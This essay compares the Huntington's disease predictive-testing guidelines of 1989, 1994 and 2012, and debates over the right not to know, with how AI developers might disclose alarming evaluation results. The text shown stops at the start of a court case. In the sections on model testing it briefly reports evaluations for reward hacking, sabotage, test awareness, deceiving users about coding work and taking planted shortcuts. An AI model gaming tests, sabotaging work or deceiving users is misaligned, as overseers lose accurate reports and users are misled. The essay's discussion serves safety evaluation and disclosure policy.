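# Huntington's predictive-testing protocols as a model for disclosing alarming AI evaluation results

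## What is being compared, and why?

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age, gets steadily worse and has no cure. Since 1986, healthy people from affected families have been able to take a predictive gene test, which shows whether the disease will or may develop later. The result can be very bad news, and it can arrive decades before the first symptom, so patient groups and neurologists agreed international guidelines on how to give it. The guidelines date from 1989 and were revised in 1994 and 2013. "The protocols" means those guidelines and the clinical practice that grew up around them: counselling first, time to reconsider, delivery in person, strict confidentiality, and the freedom to decline the result.

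The companies that build the most capable AI models (developers) test them for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Some of these tests produce alarming results, meaning results that suggest a model could cause serious harm or has begun to. Someone at the company then has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Genetics clinics have been making decisions that look rather similar for nearly forty years, so their rules might be useful to developers.

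### The disease and its test

*Huntington's disease* (Massey and McLauchlan, 2024), a primer for hospital doctors, describes a slow loss of movement control, mental health and thinking over 10 to 20 years that eventually leaves patients unable to look after themselves. The best-known sign is chorea, involuntary movements that look a little like dancing. Depression, apathy and irritability are also common, and in over 40% of people with the gene, psychiatric, behavioural and cognitive problems appear before movement problems. About 1 person in 8,000 in the UK has the disease. Most people at risk have known an affected parent (Myers, *Huntington's Disease Genetics*, 2004), so they rarely need anyone to explain what a positive result would mean.

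One altered copy of the gene, from either parent, is enough to cause the disease, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting that copy. Many more people therefore have a reason to consider testing than have the disease. In *Genetic Testing for Huntington's Disease*, the guidelines of the main American patient society, Nance, Myers and colleagues (2003) estimate that there are about five at-risk people for every person who is already ill, or 125,000 to 150,000 in the United States. A person's result also has implications for their relatives. If someone whose grandparent had the disease tests positive, the parent in between almost certainly carries the altered copy too, whether or not that parent wanted to know.

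The test itself is a count. Near the start of the gene, three letters of the DNA code (C, A and G) repeat in a row, typically 18 to 20 times in people without the disease. A laboratory estimates the number of repeats in the longer of a person's two copies. Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, set out how clinics read the number:

| CAG repeats | Name of the range | For the person tested | For the next generation |
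|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or fewer | Normal | No Huntington's disease | No known risk |
| 27 to 35 | Intermediate | No Huntington's disease | The repeat may lengthen into the disease range |
| 36 to 39 | Reduced penetrance | May or may not develop the disease | Each child has a 50% chance of inheriting the repeat, which may lengthen further |
| 40 or more | Full penetrance | Will develop the disease, barring an earlier death from something else | Each child has a 50% chance of inheriting the repeat |

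"Penetrance" is the share of people with a given gene variant who develop the disease. It is partial for people with 36 to 39 repeats and rises with the number of repeats. Roughly 30% of people with 38 repeats have symptoms by age 70, compared with about 50% of people with 39. Hensman Moss and colleagues warn that even these figures are too high for people whose gene has the usual sequence around the repeat.

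A result of 40 or more repeats means that a person will develop Huntington's disease, but it is a poor guide to when. More repeats tend to mean earlier illness, and people with 55 or more usually fall ill before they are 20. But the number of repeats explains only about 50% to 70% of the variation in age at onset. Among the patients whose records Myers plotted, those with 44 repeats first showed symptoms anywhere from age 31 to 66.

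Researchers took ten years to get to that count. In 1983 a team at Massachusetts General Hospital, using DNA from a large Venezuelan population, traced the gene to the short arm of chromosome 4. They had found a marker, a recognisable stretch of DNA that lies close to the gene and usually passes from parent to child along with it, but not yet the gene itself. From 1986 clinics could use such markers for linkage tests. They compared DNA from several relatives, some ill and some well, to work out which version of the chromosome was inherited with the disease in that family and whether the at-risk person had it. The method was slow and costly, and it depended on relatives agreeing to give blood. Nance and colleagues put its early accuracy at 95%.

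In 1993 a collaboration of six laboratories found the gene and the repeat. A direct test quickly followed, which Rosser and Jones (2021) describe in *Huntington's Disease Gene Hunters* as close to 100% accurate. Testing no longer required samples from the family.

Doctors in 1986 had no way to prevent, slow or cure Huntington's disease, and the American guidelines of 2003 still described the emotional and ethical burden of a positive result as "unbalanced by medical benefits". There is no such treatment today, though that may soon change. According to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, the US drug regulator accepted an application in November 2026 for a gene therapy that would be the first approved treatment to slow the disease, and set a target date of 1 May 2027 for its decision.

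Most at-risk people decline the test. Hensman Moss and colleagues put the share at more than 75%, and Massey and McLauchlan give the lack of a treatment as the main reason. Those who go ahead generally want an end to the uncertainty, or have a decision to make about children, work or money. One man describes in the 2025 review how he put off testing until he and his partner wanted to start a family. He had 40 repeats, and the couple are now pursuing IVF with genetic testing of the embryos. The information can therefore be useful without a cure, but its usefulness depends a good deal on who is asking and when in their life.

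### How developers test their models

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI model. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the abilities that worry people most, among them knowledge useful for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, psychological manipulation, and doing AI research. Alignment evaluations measure what the model tends to do, especially whether it behaves as its developer intended when it has a chance to do otherwise. Roughly, a bad capability result raises concern about what people might do with the model, while a bad alignment result raises concern about what the model itself might do.

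Anthropic (2026), for example, reported dangerous-capability evaluations of its model Claude Opus 4.6 separately from an alignment assessment. The alignment assessment covered reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), the model's capacity for sabotage, and whether it can tell that it is being tested. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model respects restrictions and warnings, deceives users about coding work, and leaves a honeypot (a tempting shortcut that the testers planted) alone.

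Developers run evaluations themselves and also bring in outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, to test their models or safeguards. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra's alignment tested by Apollo Research, a specialist in such tests, and by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators can often only send the model questions and read its answers, and that they tend to get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access would help, since a rushed evaluator can miss a dangerous ability or see one that is not there. Such results are much harder to trust than the count of CAG repeats in a Huntington's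 test.

What happens after a bad result depends, at least on paper, on the developer's safety framework. This is a published policy on which test results trigger which precautions, and companies give it various names: Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, set out four things that a framework should contain:

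- a way of identifying risks, including ones that nobody has thought of yet
- a statement of how much risk is acceptable, with thresholds that testers can measure
- the precautions that the company will take, such as security against theft of the model or filters on what it will answer
- rules about who decides, and who checks the decision

Each threshold is paired with precautions in an "if-then" form. If a model's test results cross a given line, protections of a given strength must be in place, and a company that cannot provide them should stop developing or releasing the model until it can. Companies' actual frameworks fall well short of this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Much of the problem was the wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious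 as pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept their word.

The public mostly learns of the results from a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. The blog post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reviews one that it says is more than 200 pages long, and treats that length as normal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is a fair example. It reports that the model can help synthesize known chemical and biological weapons but, in Anthropic's judgement, not novel ones. It also covers hacking ability, the strength of the safeguards and the risk from misalignment, which Anthropic rates as low. Some findings are unflattering. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

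*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) relates that in 2025 several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The developers released them anyway, with additional safeguards. The results were alarming because the developers had looked for reassurance and not found it, though nobody had shown that a novice could build a weapon this way. Such a result is awkward to disclose, and it differs from a Huntington's laboratory report, which gives a specific finding such as "44 repeats".

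### Two separate questions

Even so, in both cases a test warns of harm that may not have happened yet, and the news itself can do damage. According to Nance and colleagues, a person who takes the Huntington's test risks a changed view of themselves, strain with family and friends, discrimination at work, and trouble getting insurance. With AI, a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone who wants to build one. Researchers call this an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads.

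The protocols have also been a reference point for testing in other diseases. Rosser and Jones say they provided "a route map" for testing in other, rarer disorders. The review *Genetic testing for monogenic forms of motor neuron disease/amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* uses them as a comparison because that disease also begins in adulthood and has few treatments. But both uses are within medicine, and the person who gets the result is still learning about their own body or family. No published work appears to extend the comparison to AI at any length. The comparison here is an argument drawn from two separate literatures, the medical one on predictive testing and the technical and policy one on AI evaluations, and is only as strong as the parallels it rests on.

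The comparison raises the question of whether the protocols can guide how a developer delivers an alarming result, and the separate question of whether they can justify withholding one.

Delivering results well is largely a matter of skill, and even an accurate result can be delivered badly. Hensman Moss and colleagues print the account of a university graduate who had one consultation for the test and another for the result, which was positive. The graduate felt unsupported and was given out-of-date information about what the repeat count meant for the onset of symptoms, and learned of the mistake only three months later, at a local conference. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if a sound finding reached the people who must act on it without the context they need to interpret it. Developers might well benefit from what clinics have learned about avoiding this.

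A clinic withholds a Huntington's result because the person tested, who has the most at stake, asked not to know. An AI developer needs a different justification for withholding an alarming evaluation result, because the people in danger may never have heard of the test, let alone asked not to know the result.

The two cases also differ on treatment. Myers notes that at-risk people can take their time over the test, or never have it, because there is no medical urgency. A developer with a safety framework has said roughly the opposite about its own tests, that certain results call for certain precautions. Those precautions depend on the result reaching the people who have to take them.

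## What did the Huntington's protocols require?

Scientists could predict Huntington's disease several years before anyone had agreed how to use the prediction. James Gusella's team, which found the first genetic marker in 1983, shared the DNA probe for detecting it on the understanding that other laboratories would not use it on patients without talking to him first. By 1986 some doctors wanted to go ahead with testing patients. Craufurd and Harris (1986), in *Ethics of predictive testing for Huntington's chorea*, argued that they needed a code of practice.

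Craufurd and Harris feared that some people would be unable to cope with a bad result, and that relatives, employers, insurers and pension funds would press people to take the test or reveal the result. Nobody knew how likely suicides were, because studies of suicide in affected families disagreed and there was no evidence on the effects of a predictive test. In surveys, between 58% and 80% of at-risk people had said they would welcome a test.

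The code that Craufurd and Harris sketched included careful counselling beforehand, support afterwards and perhaps a ban on testing minors. They also wanted clinical trials to start immediately, so that the final rules could draw on some evidence. This partly happened. According to *Genetic testing for monogenic forms of motor neuron disease/amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, early clinics tested people within research studies that tracked the effects on them. But the first international guidelines came just three years later, so their writers still had to rely a good deal on judgement.

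### Who wrote the rules

Two organisations had already decided to set up a committee on predictive testing at their conferences in Lille in September 1985. They were the International Huntington Association, which brings together patient and family groups from different countries, and the World Federation of Neurology's research group on Huntington's disease. Both adopted the committee's first recommendations in Vancouver in the summer of 1989. After researchers found the gene in 1993, the committee revised the recommendations to fit the new direct test. The revision, *Guidelines for the molecular genetics predictive test in Huntington's disease* (1994), is worth reading closely because the 2012 version keeps its numbering and much of its wording.

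The 1994 text lists 19 past and present committee members from ten countries, including Craufurd and Nancy Wexler. *Huntington's disease research and practice* (Goh and Chiu, 2011) describes Wexler's family history. Her father, a psychoanalyst, set up a research foundation in 1968 after doctors diagnosed Huntington's disease in his wife and all three of her brothers. Wexler was therefore eligible to take the test whose rules she helped write. She became a psychologist and led the research in Venezuela that produced the samples used to find the marker.

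By the time a test existed, affected families had well-established groups that neurologists could negotiate with. Marjorie Guthrie founded what is now the Huntington's Disease Society of America after the disease killed her husband, the folk singer Woody Guthrie, in 1967. An Australian family association followed in 1973, a year after Chiu opened a specialist clinic in Melbourne.

These groups' role in writing the guidelines matters because several of the rules restrict at-risk people as well as doctors. For instance, someone who has already made up her mind still has to wait a month. If doctors alone had imposed that wait, it would have been easy to call it paternalism. It is easier to defend as a precaution that organisations of affected families chose for their own members, though they could not speak for everyone at risk, least of all people who avoid the subject altogether. The committee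 described its purpose as protecting at-risk people and wanted them to have access to the guidelines at all times, so that they could see what a clinic owed them.

The committee also expected the family organisations to lobby governments and insurers so that nobody would miss the test for lack of money, to ask laboratories about their standards, and to offer support after the result. The organisations remained involved when the guidelines came up for revision. The World Federation of Neurology's *Report for WFN Huntington Disease Research Group* (2013) describes the lay organisation as "heavily involved" in all of the guideline work.

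### One applicant, step by step

Suppose a 30-year-old woman whose father has Huntington's disease goes to a clinic in 1995, and the clinic follows the 1994 rules exactly.

The decision to take the test is hers alone, and the clinic ignores requests from anyone else, including relatives, friends, partners, doctors, insurers, employers and governments (rule 2). She also has to be an adult under her country's law (rule 2.1). The committee applied this even to adoption. A couple could not have a child tested before deciding whether to adopt, because the child could not yet choose.

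She deals with a specialised genetic counselling unit, preferably in a university department. Its team might include a geneticist, a neurologist, a social worker, a psychiatrist and someone trained in medical ethics. They check that her father has Huntington's disease (rule 6.1), because otherwise they could be testing her for the wrong disease.

Next the team gives her what the committee called "essential information", in writing as well as in conversation (rule 5). It covers a lot of ground:

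- Huntington's disease has a wide range of symptoms, and doctors can neither prevent nor cure it.
- The test can show whether she has the gene, but not when she will fall ill, how badly or with which symptoms.
- A positive result is not a diagnosis. She may carry the gene and be perfectly well.
- Genetic testing in a family sometimes reveals that a man is not the biological father.
- The result may affect her partner, her children, her father and her other relatives, as well as her job and her insurance.

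The counsellors also have to discuss what happens if the applicant does not take the test. She can put it off, or deposit a DNA sample for research or for her family's future use (rule 5.4). If she hears only about the test, she may feel that she is there to take it, so it helps to present waiting as an ordinary choice.

The clinic encourages her to bring someone she trusts, such as her husband, a friend or a social worker, to every stage (rule 3). The committee thought another at-risk person might be a poor choice, presumably because a brother or sister would also be thinking about their own chances. If she prefers to come alone, the clinic must still plan support for her.

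The team then offers a neurological examination and a psychological assessment, to record how she is before the test (rule 6.2). She may refuse both, and the clinic may not withhold the test for that reason. However, evidence of a serious psychiatric condition may be a reason to delay testing and arrange help first (rule 2.5).

She must then wait at least a month after receiving the information before deciding whether to take the test, barring exceptional circumstances such as a pregnancy (rule 8.1). Specialists are available to her throughout, but the clinic stays in touch only if she asks. Before the wait is over, the counsellor has to make sure she has understood what the team told her.

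This one-month wait comes before the applicant decides whether to be tested, so there is no result to withhold. Once the laboratory has finished the test, she should get the result as soon as reasonably possible, on a date that she, the counsellor and the centre have already agreed (rule 8.2). The protocols are therefore a poor precedent for delaying a finished result to give people time to prepare for it. They do let the applicant cancel the delivery (rule 8.4), but the clinic cannot make that choice for her.

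The counsellor must give the person tested their result in person, with their companion present, and have enough time for questions. "No result should ever be given by telephone or by mail," the committee wrote (rule 8.5). All planned follow-up must be available as soon as they hear the result (rule 8.6), so they should not leave with only a referral and a place on a waiting list.

The counsellor contacts the person tested within a week of the result, whatever it was (rule 9.2). If a month then passes without further contact, the counsellor is responsible for getting in touch again (rule 9.3). Before the test, the person and the team discuss how often to meet afterwards, and she can change the plan. Follow-up must not depend on whether she can pay.

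The committee expected clinics to offer the test only if they could provide all of this.

### Who learns the result, and when

Under Rule 4.1, the laboratory does not tell the applicant's counsellors the result until shortly before they give it to her. The committee wanted to protect her from "counselling bias".

That bias could arise while she waits for the appointment, when she may phone with a question or wonder aloud whether she wants the result after all. A counsellor who already knows that it is positive will find it difficult to talk to her in the same way as before. He might nudge her towards hearing it or away from it, or simply sound different. Not knowing the result keeps him from revealing it, but it also leaves him little time to prepare for a particular result, so he has to be ready for either.

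The rule cannot remove every source of bias, because a neurologist may notice early symptoms during the examination and strongly suspect Huntington's before the blood test. The committee asked for particular care with people who show such symptoms, but did not want clinics to turn them away automatically.

Under rule 4.2, neither counsellors nor laboratory staff may tell a third party anything about the test or its result without the applicant's written permission. The committee introduced this rule with the words "Under no circumstances", but allowed for extreme cases such as a long coma or death, when family members may ask for the result. Clinics may not approach a relative for a blood sample unless both the applicant and the relative agree (rule 4.3).

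This is a strict rule for a disease that runs in families, because one person's positive result can matter to several relatives, and the clinic left it to the applicant to tell them. The committee knew this would cause conflicts and asked counsellors to help settle them, but the result still belonged to the person who had requested it (rule 2.7).

### What changed in 2012

A working group of the European Huntington Disease Network, a research body, began reviewing the guidelines in 2008. The group included counsellors, psychologists, doctors, laboratory scientists and family members from more than 12 countries, with family members on every subgroup that drafted changes. It then put its proposals online for comment, sent them to reviewers chosen by the two original organisations, and presented them at an open session in Melbourne in 2011. The resulting paper, *Recommendations for the predictive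 genetic test in Huntington's disease* (MacLeod, Tibben and colleagues, 2012), came out in print in 2013, so people cite it under either year.

The basic sequence stayed the same. These were the main changes:

| Subject | 1994 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | Legal adulthood in the applicant's country | 18, with counselling for younger people who ask about the test |
| Laboratories | "Rigorous standards of accuracy" | Also outside quality checks, work towards accreditation, and reports that state margins of error |
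| Ambiguous results | Counsellors explain the error rate and the chance of an uninformative test | Counsellors also explain intermediate and reduced-penetrance results before the test |
| Age at onset | Counsellors have no useful information to give | Counsellors may discuss the link with repeat length, and how loose it is |
| The applicant's own doctors | No separate rule | The clinic asks for consent before writing to them |
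| Delivery in remote areas | No separate rule | A clinician known locally to the applicant may help, by prior agreement |

The earlier age rule had produced odd differences between countries, because a person could make medical decisions at 14 in Portugal, 15 in Denmark and 16 in Spain. MacLeod and colleagues admitted that a minimum age of 18 was arbitrary too. Some researchers thought that testing might do certain teenagers more good than harm, but there was no reliable evidence either way, so the group chose caution. It still recommended talking to teenagers who ask for the test instead of turning them away.

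Laboratory quality was a bigger problem than a "close to 100% accurate" test might suggest. Hensman Moss and colleagues describe a comparison of 1,326 repeat counts from 121 local laboratories with counts from a central one. The counts differed in 51% of cases. Most differences fell within accepted measurement error, but in 13.3% of all cases the gap was larger. In 36 cases the central count moved the person from "may or may not develop the disease" to "will develop it", and in 11 it did the reverse, so these people could have been counselled well but about the wrong result.

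The rule on ambiguous results reflects what researchers had learned since 1994, when the committee could say only that it needed "much more information" about what repeat numbers meant. By 2012, researchers estimated that 2% to 6% of the general population have a repeat in the intermediate range, which will not make them ill but may lengthen in their children. Lahiri, in the February 2026 guide *Genetics and genetic testing in Huntington's disease*, puts the figure at 6% to 8%. People who expect a yes or no should learn that the result may be neither before they receive it.

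MacLeod and colleagues recommended that counsellors suggest telling the family doctor the result, explain the arguments for and against, and accept a refusal except in the most exceptional circumstances. A doctor who knows the result can offer support and spot the first symptoms. But the result then sits in a medical file that an insurer or employer may one day see, and some people had already asked clinics not to send their doctor a letter.

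They also loosened the general rule on confidentiality slightly, changing "Under no circumstances" to "As a rule" and written permission to explicit permission. They kept the ban on giving results by telephone or mail, but Lahiri writes that clinics in England and Wales now usually give results in person or by video.

The plan in 2011 was to review the guidelines every two years, but Lahiri still tells clinics to follow the 2012 text.

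### Guidance and law

Neither the 1989 committee nor its successors could force a clinic to do anything. The 1994 guidelines were firmly worded, but they were professional guidance. MacLeod and colleagues said their recommendations were "not intended as rigid rules". The Huntington's Disease Society of America likewise wrote of the procedures in its *Genetic Testing Protocol for Huntington's Disease* (2016) that "they are not regulations". The society lists centres that appear to meet its standards, but it does not certify them and cannot check how they carry out testing.

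Many clinics adopted the guidelines anyway. Saint-Luc (2020), a Belgian hospital, tells applicants that all of the country's genetics centres have accepted the full set. According to *1993–2014*, a paper on two decades of testing at the University of Genoa, the university has based its procedure on the guidelines since 1989, and a geneticist and a psychologist see each applicant together. In Scotland, *Deciding whether to have the genetic test*, from the National Care Framework for Huntington's Disease, makes the international protocol the standard unless clinicians decide to use a local alternative. The Australian state of Victoria went further. Goh and Chiu wrote in 2011 that counselling before a predictive test had been mandatory there for 18 years.

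Guidance also lets clinics omit some steps. The American protocol of 2016 consists of a telephone call, two visits and a follow-up. At the first visit the applicant has counselling, signs the consent form and, if the clinic is comfortable about her safety, gives blood. The society wants people to have enough time to reconsider but sets no minimum, so clinics can skip the one-month wait in the international guidelines. It also lets clinicians stop the test if they believe it would harm the applicant, which gives them more power than the 1994 text did. The society named counselling beforehand, informed consent and results in person as the three elements that experience had shown to be essential.

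Individual clinics can also fall short. In the account that Hensman Moss and colleagues print, the graduate whose positive result came with outdated information also got no offer of further counselling. The international guidelines at the time called for support from the moment of the result and contact within a week. The graduate therefore had good reason to complain, but the guidelines were not legally binding.

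The limits of guidance are clearest in rules about people outside the clinic. Rule 2.3 says that nobody should suffer discrimination because of a Huntington's test, but a committee of neurologists and family groups has no authority over insurers. The American society warns that federal law does not protect applicants for life, disability or long-term care insurance, and advises people to consider buying these policies before being tested. Goh and Chiu reported in 2011 that Australian life insurers often required applicants who had been tested to disclose the result, so an applicant might have to reveal it even if her clinic kept it confidential.

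Government policies can also make the rules harder to follow, even when they have nothing to do with Huntington's disease. Denmark planned to start automatically releasing all laboratory results, including genetic tests, to patients in February 2025. Mocanu, Lindquist and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Predictive testing for Huntington's disease in a digital age* that this conflicted with most of the rules on delivering results. The person would get a notification of her result on a date she hadn't agreed with a counsellor, possibly when she was alone. She might open the result by accident after deciding she did not want to know.

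Mocanu and colleagues asked for clinicians to control the release of results. They recognized that some patients prefer quick online access and that it can help people prepare for an appointment, but they thought a Huntington's result was too serious for it. Where a health system allows no exceptions, they recommended that counselling also cover when the notification will come, what the report will look like, and whether to leave it unopened until the appointment or open it with someone at hand. They acknowledged that some risk would remain and that patients, laboratories and clinics would have more to coordinate.

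## How far did the right not to know reach?

The protocols tried to protect the right not to know, which is a person's claim not to be given information about their own health or genes. A Danish patient who decides not to see her result but then opens it by accident loses that protection. The term covers three easily confused claims. A person may refuse to take a test, refuse to hear a result that already exists, or stop the clinic from telling anyone else. An AI developer that wanted to apply this right to evaluation results would have to say which claim it meant, and whether anyone could hold such a right at all.

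### What the protocols granted

The right to refuse the test has the fullest support, since the choice belongs to the at-risk person alone. The *Guidelines for the molecular genetics predictive test in Huntington's disease* also say that nobody should add the test to routine blood work without specific permission, and that in principle this should apply even to people who already have symptoms (rule 2.6). Asking a relative for blood to help with someone else's test could also invade the relative's privacy, because they may be ill and not have noticed, or not want to admit it (comment 5.2.2).

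Rule 8.4 covers refusing a result. In 1994 the person tested could decide, up to the date fixed for delivery, not to receive the result. MacLeod and colleagues changed this to "at any time", so she can now refuse even after sitting down in the counsellor's office to hear it. If she cancels before the laboratory has told her counsellors the result, they have nothing to hide from her.

The 2012 text narrowed the confidentiality exception for death or a long coma, so that only relatives whose own risk depends on the result may ask for it. Under another exception, if someone deposits DNA for research and then dies, the family may ask to use the sample when they cannot get an informative result without it (rule 5.4.4). Confidentiality also covers only what the clinic discloses, so a woman cannot stop her daughter from taking the test, even if the daughter's result would reveal the mother's.

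All of these are claims against a clinic. *The Right Not to Know* (Davies and Savulescu, 2020) makes the same point about the right in general, arguing that it requires particular professionals to keep quiet. A right to ignorance would be much broader, because anyone could violate it by talking. In the paper's example, Jane's father tells her he has Huntington's disease. She learns something about her own risk, perhaps against her wishes, but he has not violated her right not to know, because she holds it only against people such as her doctor.

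### Does ignorance make people less free?

Some philosophers reject even this modest right. Both sides argue mostly from autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life.

Harris and Keywood (2001), in *Ignorance, information and autonomy*, argued that autonomy usually supports giving people information. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, quotes their main example, in which someone who has five years to live but thinks she has twenty-five will have the wrong priorities and may defeat her own plans. She is not really governing her life, because she lacks a fact on which her choices depend. Bortolotti also quotes Rosamond Rhodes, who objected on logical grounds that if autonomy is my reason for directing my own life, it cannot also be my reason for giving up that control. According to Takala and Häyry (2000), in *Genetic Ignorance, Moral Obligations and Social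 Duties*, Rhodes concluded that people sometimes have a duty to find out about their genetic disorders.

Harris and Keywood objected to the word "right", which they took to mean an entitlement that overrides competing claims. They did not want doctors to force bad news on everyone, but they thought a person's wish not to know should be weighed on equal terms with other people's interests.

Harris (2020) later took a harder line in *Is there a right not to know?*, writing that patients have such a right against health professionals only if the professionals, or the rules of their profession, have granted it. He thought there was no moral right and should be no legal one, because either would conflict with freedom of speech. This argument seems too broad, since it would also count against medical confidentiality, which restricts doctors' speech a good deal and which few people want to end.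 In any case, a clinic that follows the protocols has granted the right through rule 8.4, so even Harris could accept that its patients have it.

Defenders of the right, including the bioethicist Roberto Andorno, reply that people can choose ignorance autonomously. Davies and Savulescu explain how by distinguishing informational decisions, about whether to receive a fact, from practical decisions, about what to do with one's life, which may depend on that fact. Someone from a Huntington's family can learn all about the disease, know that her risk is 50%, and decide on that basis not to find out more. Her informational decision is well informed, although some of her later practical decisions, about a pension for example, will be less so. She has knowingly given up some later autonomy.

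Davies and Savulescu test this against an example from John Stuart Mill. A traveller is about to cross a bridge that you know is unsafe. Mill thought that you may seize him for long enough to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river, but that you must then let him cross if he insists. The traveller is warned whether he wants it or not, which seems to count against the right not to know, but the warning relies on the safe assumption that he would rather hear it than fall. A doctor cannot assume this about a Huntington's result. The patient might want children very much and know that a positive result would stop her from having them. There is also rarely only one chance to tell her.

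Bortolotti replies differently that what matters in autonomy is self-authorship, which she thinks means that a person's choices reflect her own beliefs, desires and values. In her example, Gina never discovers that she is infertile. Her plan to have children is less likely to succeed, but it is still her plan. She would be less autonomous if she did not really want children and had only absorbed the expectations of the people around her, because then the plan would not be hers. Ignorance of a gene, like ignorance of infertility, can make a person's plan fail, but the plan is still her own.

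This is a good but limited answer to the charge of incoherence. Bortolotti says she is not defending the right itself, and she agrees with Harris and Keywood that a choice not to know should not override every other consideration. Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, would drop the language of rights and treat the wish not to know as one consideration among several in a medical decision.

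Laurie, a lawyer at Edinburgh, bases the right not to know on privacy. He agrees with Andorno that unwanted knowledge can damage a person's psychological integrity, and that doctors should respect a known wish not to hear it. But he argues that people are also entitled to some psychological privacy, which an unwarranted disclosure invades. The privacy argument is useful where autonomy is a poor guide, especially when someone has never expressed a wish because she doesn't know there is anything to refuse.

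It is hard to find out whether someone would rather not know. As Davies and Savulescu point out, a doctor who asks whether you want to know about a particular risk has already told you that she is thinking about it. Similarly, offering to discuss the bridge's safety with Mill's traveller would suggest that it may be unsafe. The 2014 article *Recognizing the Right Not to Know* mentions a related complaint, that the right places impossible responsibilities on others. Berkman would avoid the problem by having doctors return high-value genetic findings by default, without first asking about preferences.

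People at risk of Huntington's disease usually know their family history and come to the clinic themselves, so they largely understand what they would be refusing. Davies and Savulescu call the disease unusual for that reason. They contrast it with the case of a patient whose doctor says that "something has come up" in a test. A patient who refuses to hear more has not made a minimally informed decision, because he has no idea what he is turning down. The right not to know is therefore strongest in the disease the protocols were written for, and the case for it weakens when people know less about what they are refusing.

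### What the treaties say

By 1997 the right not to know had reached international law. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, binds the states that ratify it. Under Article 10(2), everyone "is entitled to know any information collected about his or her health", but "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed".

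UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* followed in November 1997. Under Article 5(c), each person's right "to decide whether or not to be informed of the results" of a genetic examination "should be respected". The softer "should" suits a declaration, which UNESCO described as a moral commitment and left to states to put into practice.

Both texts deal with the three claims in separate provisions, much as the protocols do:

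| | Huntington's protocols | Oviedo Convention | UNESCO declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the test | Rule 2: the person's sole choice | Article 5: free and informed consent | Article 5(b): prior, free and informed consent |
| Refusing the result | Rule 8.4 | Article 10(2) | Article 5(c) |
| Keeping the result from others | Rule 4.2 | Article 10(1): respect for private life | Article 7: confidentiality |
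| Main exceptions | Coma or death; deposited DNA | Article 10(3): the patient's own interests; article 26: other people's rights, public health, public safety, crime | Article 9: limits on consent and confidentiality, set by law for compelling reasons |

Article 26 of the Oviedo Convention lists some provisions, such as the ban on genetic discrimination, that states may not restrict on the grounds in the table. The list does not include Article 10, which contains the right not to know, so states may restrict that right on those grounds.

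According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, if a patient consents to the removal of a cyst but doesn't want to know what it is, the doctor should respect that. But if knowing about a predisposition is the only way for someone to take preventive measures, national law may let the doctor tell him anyway. It may also do so when his condition puts other people at risk. National law has to balance one person's wish not to know against another's interest in the information when the two conflict.

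Nobody can yet prevent Huntington's disease, so the exception for preventive measures barely applies to it. That could change if regulators approve a treatment that slows the disease, especially if it works best before symptoms appear. A patient who refused her result would then also be giving up a chance of treatment.

### When a daughter's result exposes her father

Families often have to do this balancing themselves. Suppose a man's mother had Huntington's disease, which puts his risk at 50% and his adult daughter's at 25%. She wants to be tested, but he does not want to know his status. A positive result for her would reveal that he carries the mutation too.

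A daughter's negative result also gives her father welcome news about his own risk, which he did not ask for. Before the test there are four equally likely cases. In two he does not have the gene, in the third he has it and passed it on, and in the fourth he has it and did not pass it on. Her negative result rules out the third case. He has the gene in only one of the remaining three, so his risk falls from a half to a third (ignoring his age, which also affects the odds).

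Under rule 2.4, clinics are to take "extreme care" when a test would reveal something about a person who has not asked for it. In the comment beside the rule, the 1994 committee described a conflict between an adult child who wants to know and a parent who does not, and asked counsellors to make every effort to find a solution that satisfied both. If none could be found, a considerable majority of the representatives from the family organisations thought that the adult child's right to know should take priority over the parent's right not to know.

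Most of the representatives put the child first. This is striking because their organisations had members on both sides of such disputes, and an at-risk parent might have been expected to defend his own peace of mind.

MacLeod and colleagues kept the instruction to seek a solution but dropped the sentence about who should prevail. They gave reasons for many of their changes but not for this one, so it is unclear whether opinion had shifted or the group preferred not to set a general rule. The rest of the text still seems to favour the daughter, because the rule against considering third parties' requests would, on an ordinary reading, cover her father's request that she not take the test.

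In practice she may take the test and try to keep the result from him. Bortolotti describes a similar pair, George and his father Francis, and doubts that George could hide a positive result. He would have to keep it from someone who knows him well, possibly for years, while making decisions about children and work that might reveal it. The father may still find out even if the clinic keeps its promise of silence.

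### ABC v St George's

An English court considered a conflict in which a father knew about his Huntington's diagnosis but his daughter did not. The Quarterly Medical Law Review's *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (2020) quotes the judge, Mrs Justice Yip, calling the facts "tragic and unusual".

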